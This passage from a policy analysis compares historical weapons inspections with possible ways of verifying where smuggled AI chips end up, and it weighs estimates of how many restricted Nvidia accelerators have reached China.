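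The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it can take up to 108 hours after the arrival to let the inspectors inside. It could therefore keep them out of the building for five days after the first notice. Until then, the inspectors can check trucks leaving the site, but not people or private cars. This may be acceptable for chemical weapons, because a production line is hard to remove and leaves residues. But a few cars could easily remove the several hundred accelerators that an operator most wanted to hide, even if they couldn't carry away all 16,000 in a site with 2,000 servers.

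Once inside, inspectors are subject to managed access, a set of rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers, cover computers and log them off, restrict what the inspectors analyse, and limit them to a certain number of rooms of their choice. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

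Managed access is a useful model for protecting customers' data during a visit, but an AI agreement couldn't copy its text, because the computers would be the objects under inspection. The operator would still be allowed to protect its customers' drives but not to cover the boards, and inspectors would choose servers instead of rooms.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though governments have accused other members of having secret chemical weapons programs. An accuser would risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether a powerful state would honor it. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Any government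 could give the same reason for keeping inspectors out of a data center that its army uses.

### North Korea's refusal

The International Atomic Energy Agency has tried to use a similar power. Under its standard agreements, it can ask for a special inspection if the information from the state and from routine visits isn't enough. The agency needs the state's agreement to get access to additional places, but its board can declare the matter urgent and require the state to act.

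In 1992 Romania's new government itself asked for a special inspection to expose secret plutonium work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the inspection went smoothly. In February 1993 the agency requested one in North Korea, where samples suggested that the government had produced more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold the resulting waste, and the agency wanted to take samples there.

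North Korea refused to admit the inspectors, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to let the inspectors in, but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a month later, but the inspectors never got to examine the two sites.

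The agency knew exactly where it wanted to go, had physical evidence from earlier visits and had a legal basis for the request. An investigator looking for diverted chips would probably have less. Other governments could infer from the refusal that North Korea was probably hiding something, and an AI agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself. That would justify sanctions, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to the chips.

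### Iraq after 1991

Unlike a treaty body, the Security Council can bind a state that never agreed to its decisions. It used this power on Iraq on 3 April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons program under international supervision. An embargo on Iraqi oil would stay in place until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

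Inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice, take samples and copy documents. Iraq obstructed them anyway:

- In June 1991 guards kept a team out of a military site near Fallujah while trucks left by another exit. The inspectors photographed the cargo, which included equipment for enriching uranium, as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.
- That September Iraq held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because they wouldn't give back documents about its nuclear weapons program.
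- In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry, where they expected to find missile records. A team got in 23 days after the first attempt and found nothing of use.

UN teams still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and the photographs from Fallujah helped force Iraq to admit to its enrichment program. Persistence mattered more than any single visit, because inspectors stayed for years and could follow up on what they had missed. But Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return for almost four years.

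These powers depended on Iraq having lost a war and on the Council's permanent members agreeing to impose them. China is a permanent member, so it can veto any resolution that would send inspectors to Shanghai, or to Malaysia or another country that hosts Chinese companies' servers. For chips, the Council could at most help against a state that no permanent member wanted to protect.

### Libya and the BBC China

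Libya gave inspectors more access than Iraq did, although nobody had ordered it to. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. The owner agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts. A Malaysian factory had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

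Libya had been secretly discussing its weapons programs with Britain and the United States since March 2003. After centrifuge parts bound for Libya were seized from the ship BBC China in Italy, Libya let American and British experts visit its sites, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents to the United States, and a ship took more than 1,000 tonnes in March. When another container of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, which the search in Italy had missed, arrived in Libya, the Libyan government reported it.

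Historians disagree about how much the seizure of the parts mattered. Muammar Gaddafi's government already wanted an end to American sanctions and had just watched the United States invade Iraq. But after the seizure Libya could no longer plausibly deny the program, and the visits probably happened sooner as a result.

Governments could use seized AI servers in a similar way. Malaysia's 102 seized servers, for example, could be used as evidence of what a company ordered, to support a request that the destination country show what the company had received before. The request would work best if that country wanted something in return. Libya gave up equipment that had not yet produced any enriched uranium in exchange for the end of its isolation, but a state whose AI companies depend on smuggled chips every day would be giving up far more.

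### Whether pressure can secure consent

Inspectors got what they wanted in Libya and Romania, where the governments had decided to cooperate, which suggests that a legal right to enter isn't necessary. They got much less in Iraq and nothing at the two disputed sites in North Korea, although they had a legal basis in both countries. Supporters of trade pressure can therefore argue that the United States should make cooperation worthwhile and worry less about treaty language.

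The United States puts considerable pressure on Southeast Asia. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was the country's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion ($15 billion). After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A government in that position has good reason to open one suspicious data center to inspectors to protect the rest of the industry. Singapore has already offered to help the United States check how companies there use advanced chips.

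But Malaysia also has reasons not to offend Beijing. China accounted for about RM38 billion of that investment, and some Malaysian data centers depend on Chinese customers. A likely compromise is for Malaysia to inspect the sites itself and tell Washington what it finds. That would be enough to trace the chips if Malaysia shares the serial numbers.

Pressure is much less promising in China. Smuggled chips are there because their owners couldn't get them lawfully, so a threat to cut off lawful supplies has little force. By admitting inspectors, the Chinese government would also be helping a rival enforce rules that China rejects. The United States has also been reluctant to use the pressure it has. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that before Megaspeed, the United States had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025.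 It also reports that, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, the United States had held back listings of more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks.

Inspectors are unlikely to get access to diverted chips in China under today's export controls. They would have a better chance under an AI agreement that China had joined for its own reasons. The Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile bases from 1988 because Soviet inspectors could visit American ones. China might accept foreign inspectors in its data centers if its own inspectors could enter data centers in Virginia and Texas. But the Soviet and American inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, and could not search wherever they liked.

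BIS already has records that could settle much of this disagreement. For each country, it could publish how many end-use checks it requested, how many the host government delayed or refused, how long the others took to arrange, and how often officers opened the equipment and read its serial numbers. If checks on AI servers in Malaysia and Singapore typically happened within a few days, pressure would be getting inspectors in quickly enough to matter. If they took months, smugglers would have time to move the hardware even in countries with friendly governments.

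A harder test would be to ask to see specific machines. The United States could ask Malaysia to have Gigabyte's customer show American officials the GB300 rack in person, and ask China to let them see the rack that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged to its bank. Malaysia would probably agree to some version of this. If China also agreed and let the officials open the rack, the case against relying on consent would be much weaker.

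## How much of the diverted hardware each occasion can reach, and how soon

Investigators can ask to see the rack in Shanghai only because a borrower listed its serial number, and they can't ask to see machines they don't know about. Evidence from seizures, inspections and repair shops is a good guide to the whole trade only if the chips found there resemble those still undetected.

### How many chips have reached China

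The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. It puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, so a B200 counts as about two and a half. The median estimate of the number of physical chips is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that it ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

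Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells in a year, then adds chips that bypass the dealers, which gives about 700,000.

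The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI's median guess is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If known cases account for 100,000 chips that actually reached China, the total is 125,000 at the high rate and one million at the low rate. The two calculations roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, although they rely on some of the same press reports.

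A newer and much higher estimate comes from the research company SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China (reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*). SemiAnalysis used its own model of where accelerators are made and sent, and gave neither a range nor a number of chips. Tom's Hardware divided the 1.5 gigawatts by the rated power of one chip to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s.

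Those conversions are probably too high. By Epoch AI's estimate, 1.5 million B200s would equal about 3.8 million H100s, but all of China's AI computing equaled only about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis was counting the power of whole servers, at about 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator, the total would be 1.2 million chips. That total is within Epoch AI's range if the chips were all H100s or H200s, and some of them will have arrived in 2026, after the date of Epoch AI's estimate.

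By October 2026, US officials had also raised their mid-2025 estimate of about 25,000 chips to more than 115,000, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

Nvidia describes the problem as tiny, putting diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it includes an allowance for undiscovered smuggling, which Nvidia's figure leaves out. Jensen Huang acknowledged in December Senate testimony that smuggling happens, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

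Older estimates describe a much smaller trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Inspectors have a better chance of reaching the rented ones, because many are in countries that cooperate with Washington.

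### Seizures compared with the trade

The Malaysian seizures linked to one network total more than RM100 million, or about $24.5 million at the exchange rate CNA used in October. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege sales of $2.5 billion:

24.5 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percent

The 1 percent only shows how small the Malaysian seizures are next to one alleged scheme. It is not Malaysia's success rate, because the two involve different flows of hardware. The Malaysian seizures that customs has dated took place in 2026, while the Supermicro sales were in 2024 and 2025, and Engadget identifies the buyer as a company in Bangkok.

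China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The seizures equal about 0.8 percent of the $3.2 billion gap. The seizures and the trade figures still don't cover the same years, and some of the gap may not come from diversion, since countries can record goods in transit differently.

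Counting chips gives a similar result. If each server or baseboard held eight accelerators, officials seized about 2,700 in Secaucus, Taiwan and Malaysia, or about 0.6 percent of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Almost half of the seized chips date from 2026, after the period Epoch AI covered. Governments may also have made other seizures without announcing them, but even ten times as many seized chips would be less than 6 percent of the estimate.

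Officials recover much more from a network they have already found. Taiwanese prosecutors seized 56 of the 130 servers in their case, or 43 percent. In Operation Gatekeeper, US authorities seized hardware and cash worth roughly a third of the $160 million in shipments that GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* attributes to the ring. But in the Supermicro case, prosecutors do not appear to have announced recovering any of the servers that allegedly reached China.

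Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Investigators eventually learn about one smuggled chip in four, if Epoch's median guess is right, but they have probably handled fewer than one in a hundred.

### Careless smugglers and careful ones

A small sample can be useful if it is representative, but customs is more likely to catch smugglers who make mistakes. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 shipments to China. Careless smugglers send 200 of them, and customs seizes 5 percent of those. Careful smugglers send the other 800, and customs seizes 1 percent. Customs then has 10 shipments from careless smugglers and 8 from careful ones, so careless smugglers account for more than half of the seizures but only a fifth of the shipments.

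Suppose also that 90 percent of the careless shipments go through a large airport and 80 percent are for small buyers, such as universities and start-ups. For the careful shipments, the figures are 30 percent and 20 percent.

| | All 1,000 shipments | The 18 seized |
|---|---|---|
| From careless smugglers | 20% | 56% |
| Through a large airport | 42% | 63% |
| For small buyers | 32% | 53% |

Most diverted chips don't go through airports, and about two-thirds are for large buyers. Most seizures, however, involve chips going through airports to small buyers. Seizing ten times as many shipments wouldn't correct this bias if customs still caught careless smugglers five times as often as careful ones. An analyst who knew that ratio could correct for it by dividing the number of careless shipments seized by five, which would give the true mix of 2 careless shipments to 8 careful ones, but nobody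 knows the real ratio.

Some of the cases look careless. The Secaucus group let a stranger see Nvidia hardware labelled with an invented brand. Tom's Hardware reported that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips in China Telecom's network because it could reach their monitoring software from outside. Such software sometimes doesn't require a password. Lava would not have found the chips this way if their owner had secured the software, and even with access it couldn't tell where they physically were.

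The Taiwanese case is more informative because, according to Tom's Hardware, the authorities came across it during a drug investigation. The group had used shell companies and bought through a firm approved to buy such chips, and most of its servers had already reached China. This is only one case, but it suggests that ordinary export checks miss well-organized smugglers.

Officials' choices also affect which cases become public. Commerce Department investigators turned to the FBI because chip smuggling cases "died inside Commerce," according to a source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. GZERO Media counts roughly six US prosecutions so far, too few to show what is typical.

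The known cases may still be a fair guide to which chips smugglers want and which suppliers they use. Epoch AI found large numbers of Blackwell chips both in allegations about exporters and in reports from Chinese dealers, and Supermicro servers appear in both.

They are a worse guide to the final users. Epoch AI estimates that dealers and brokers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, and that users arrange the rest themselves. Reporters can find dealers because dealers have to advertise, but a large company or military agency that smuggles its own chips doesn't have to. Public records still reveal some sensitive users. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes in its procurement records had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

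### When inspectors could reach a chip

In the table, C marks entries based on a documented case, including allegations in court, and R marks those based on reasoning. The delay starts when someone diverts the chip.

| Where the chip is | Delay | What it proves about the final user | Who controls access | How the owner can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, port or airport (seizure) | None to a few weeks (C) | Little, since the papers often name a middleman (C) | The state where the goods are (C) | False labels and declarations (C) |
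| Declared site (inspection) | Seven months in the Supermicro case (C) | Whether the declared user has it, but not who else might (R) | The operator and the host state (C) | Replicas, or refusing to open boxes (C) |
| Chinese dealer's stock (purchase) | Weeks or months (R) | Nothing, since no user has it yet (R) | The dealer (R) | Importing without a dealer (R) |
| Repair shop | Months to five years (R) | Who sent it, if the shop will say (R) | The shop and the host state (C) | Repairing in-house (R) |
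| Product with a diverted die inside (teardown) | About two years for Huawei's Ascend 910B (C) | Which company built it into a product (C) | Anyone who can buy the product (C) | Selling only to trusted customers (R) |
| Reseller or shredder (decommissioning) | Five years or more (R) | The last owner, if records survive (R) | The owner, then the reseller (R) | Running it longer or shredding it privately (R) |
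| Recycler or container (e-waste) | Six years or more (R) | Almost nothing (R) | The recycler and customs (R) | Shredding it first (R) |
| Undeclared site (insider) | Weeks to years (R) | Possibly the user's name, from contracts or logs (R) | The insider, then the owner and host state (R) | Few staff and many small sites (R) |
| Undeclared site (loan papers, no handling) | About a year for the Shanghai rack (C) | Which company pledged it (C) | The bank and the Chinese government (R) | Leaving out serial numbers (C) |

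Repair shops could in principle see far more diverted chips than customs does. At the failure rates derived from Meta's figures, 27,000 to 41,000 of 466,000 accelerators would fail each year, at least ten times the total from the published seizures. But nearly all of them would fail in China, out of foreign inspectors' reach.

Dealers handle most of the chips and have them much earlier. An investigator posing as a customer could buy boards soon after they arrived. Epoch AI thinks some dealers sell about 200 chips a year and others 12,000, so a representative sample would need more boards from the large dealers, though they may sell only in bulk. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

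Waiting for servers to retire would take too long for most purposes. Epoch AI's medians suggest that more than half of the smuggled chips arrived in 2025, so those chips would leave service in 2030 or 2031 on a normal five- or six-year schedule. Owners may keep them longer. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers has tripled, to as much as $82,000.

Inspections can happen sooner, but the owner can refuse to open boxes. Huang said Megaspeed did so when Nvidia's staff visited. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in keeping the customer.

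### Data that would settle the question

Random inspections would be the best way to find out how many chips are missing. In 2023 CNAS proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips and check a random selection every two weeks. Owners could mail a chip to a US trade office at short notice, using the procedures data centers already have for replacing faulty ones. CNAS calculated that checking one chip in 2,000 each year would give a 90 percent chance of detecting within six months that 10,000 or more had gone missing.

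A similar sample could test Nvidia's claim that diversion is negligible. Nvidia says tens of millions of its processors are in service in approved countries. If the registry listed 20 million and 466,000 of those were in China, inspectors checking 2,000 at random would find about 47 missing, give or take 13. If only half a percent were missing, they would find about 10, give or take 6. At CNAS's estimate of $200 per inspection, the checks would cost $400,000, on top of about $11 million a year for staff and equipment.

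BIS would have to follow up every missing chip, since some would have broken or changed hands lawfully. Chips from newer racks would also be harder to mail, because several accelerators share a tray. The sample would show how many chips had left their declared owners, but not who has them now.

Serial numbers from seizures would help with that. For each seized chip, governments could publish the model, the first buyer's country, and the dates of sale and seizure. They could also give each first buyer a code, so that researchers could see when two seizures led back to the same company. They could keep the serial numbers private, because publishing them might help counterfeiters.

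Researchers could then compare the first buyers of the seized chips with the first buyers of chips bought from dealers or photographed in repair shops in China. Suppose the seized chips came from 20 first buyers and the chips in China from 30, with 6 buyers on both lists. If the two samples were independent, the total number of buyers supplying smugglers would be about 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100. Careless buyers would probably appear on both lists more often than careful ones, so the true number would be higher.

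The same lists could be used to test whether seizures are representative. Seizures would be a reasonable guide to the trade if the seized chips and the chips in China came from the same kinds of buyers in similar proportions. If most of the chips in China came from large cloud companies that never appear in the seizure records, the seizures would reflect a different kind of smuggler.
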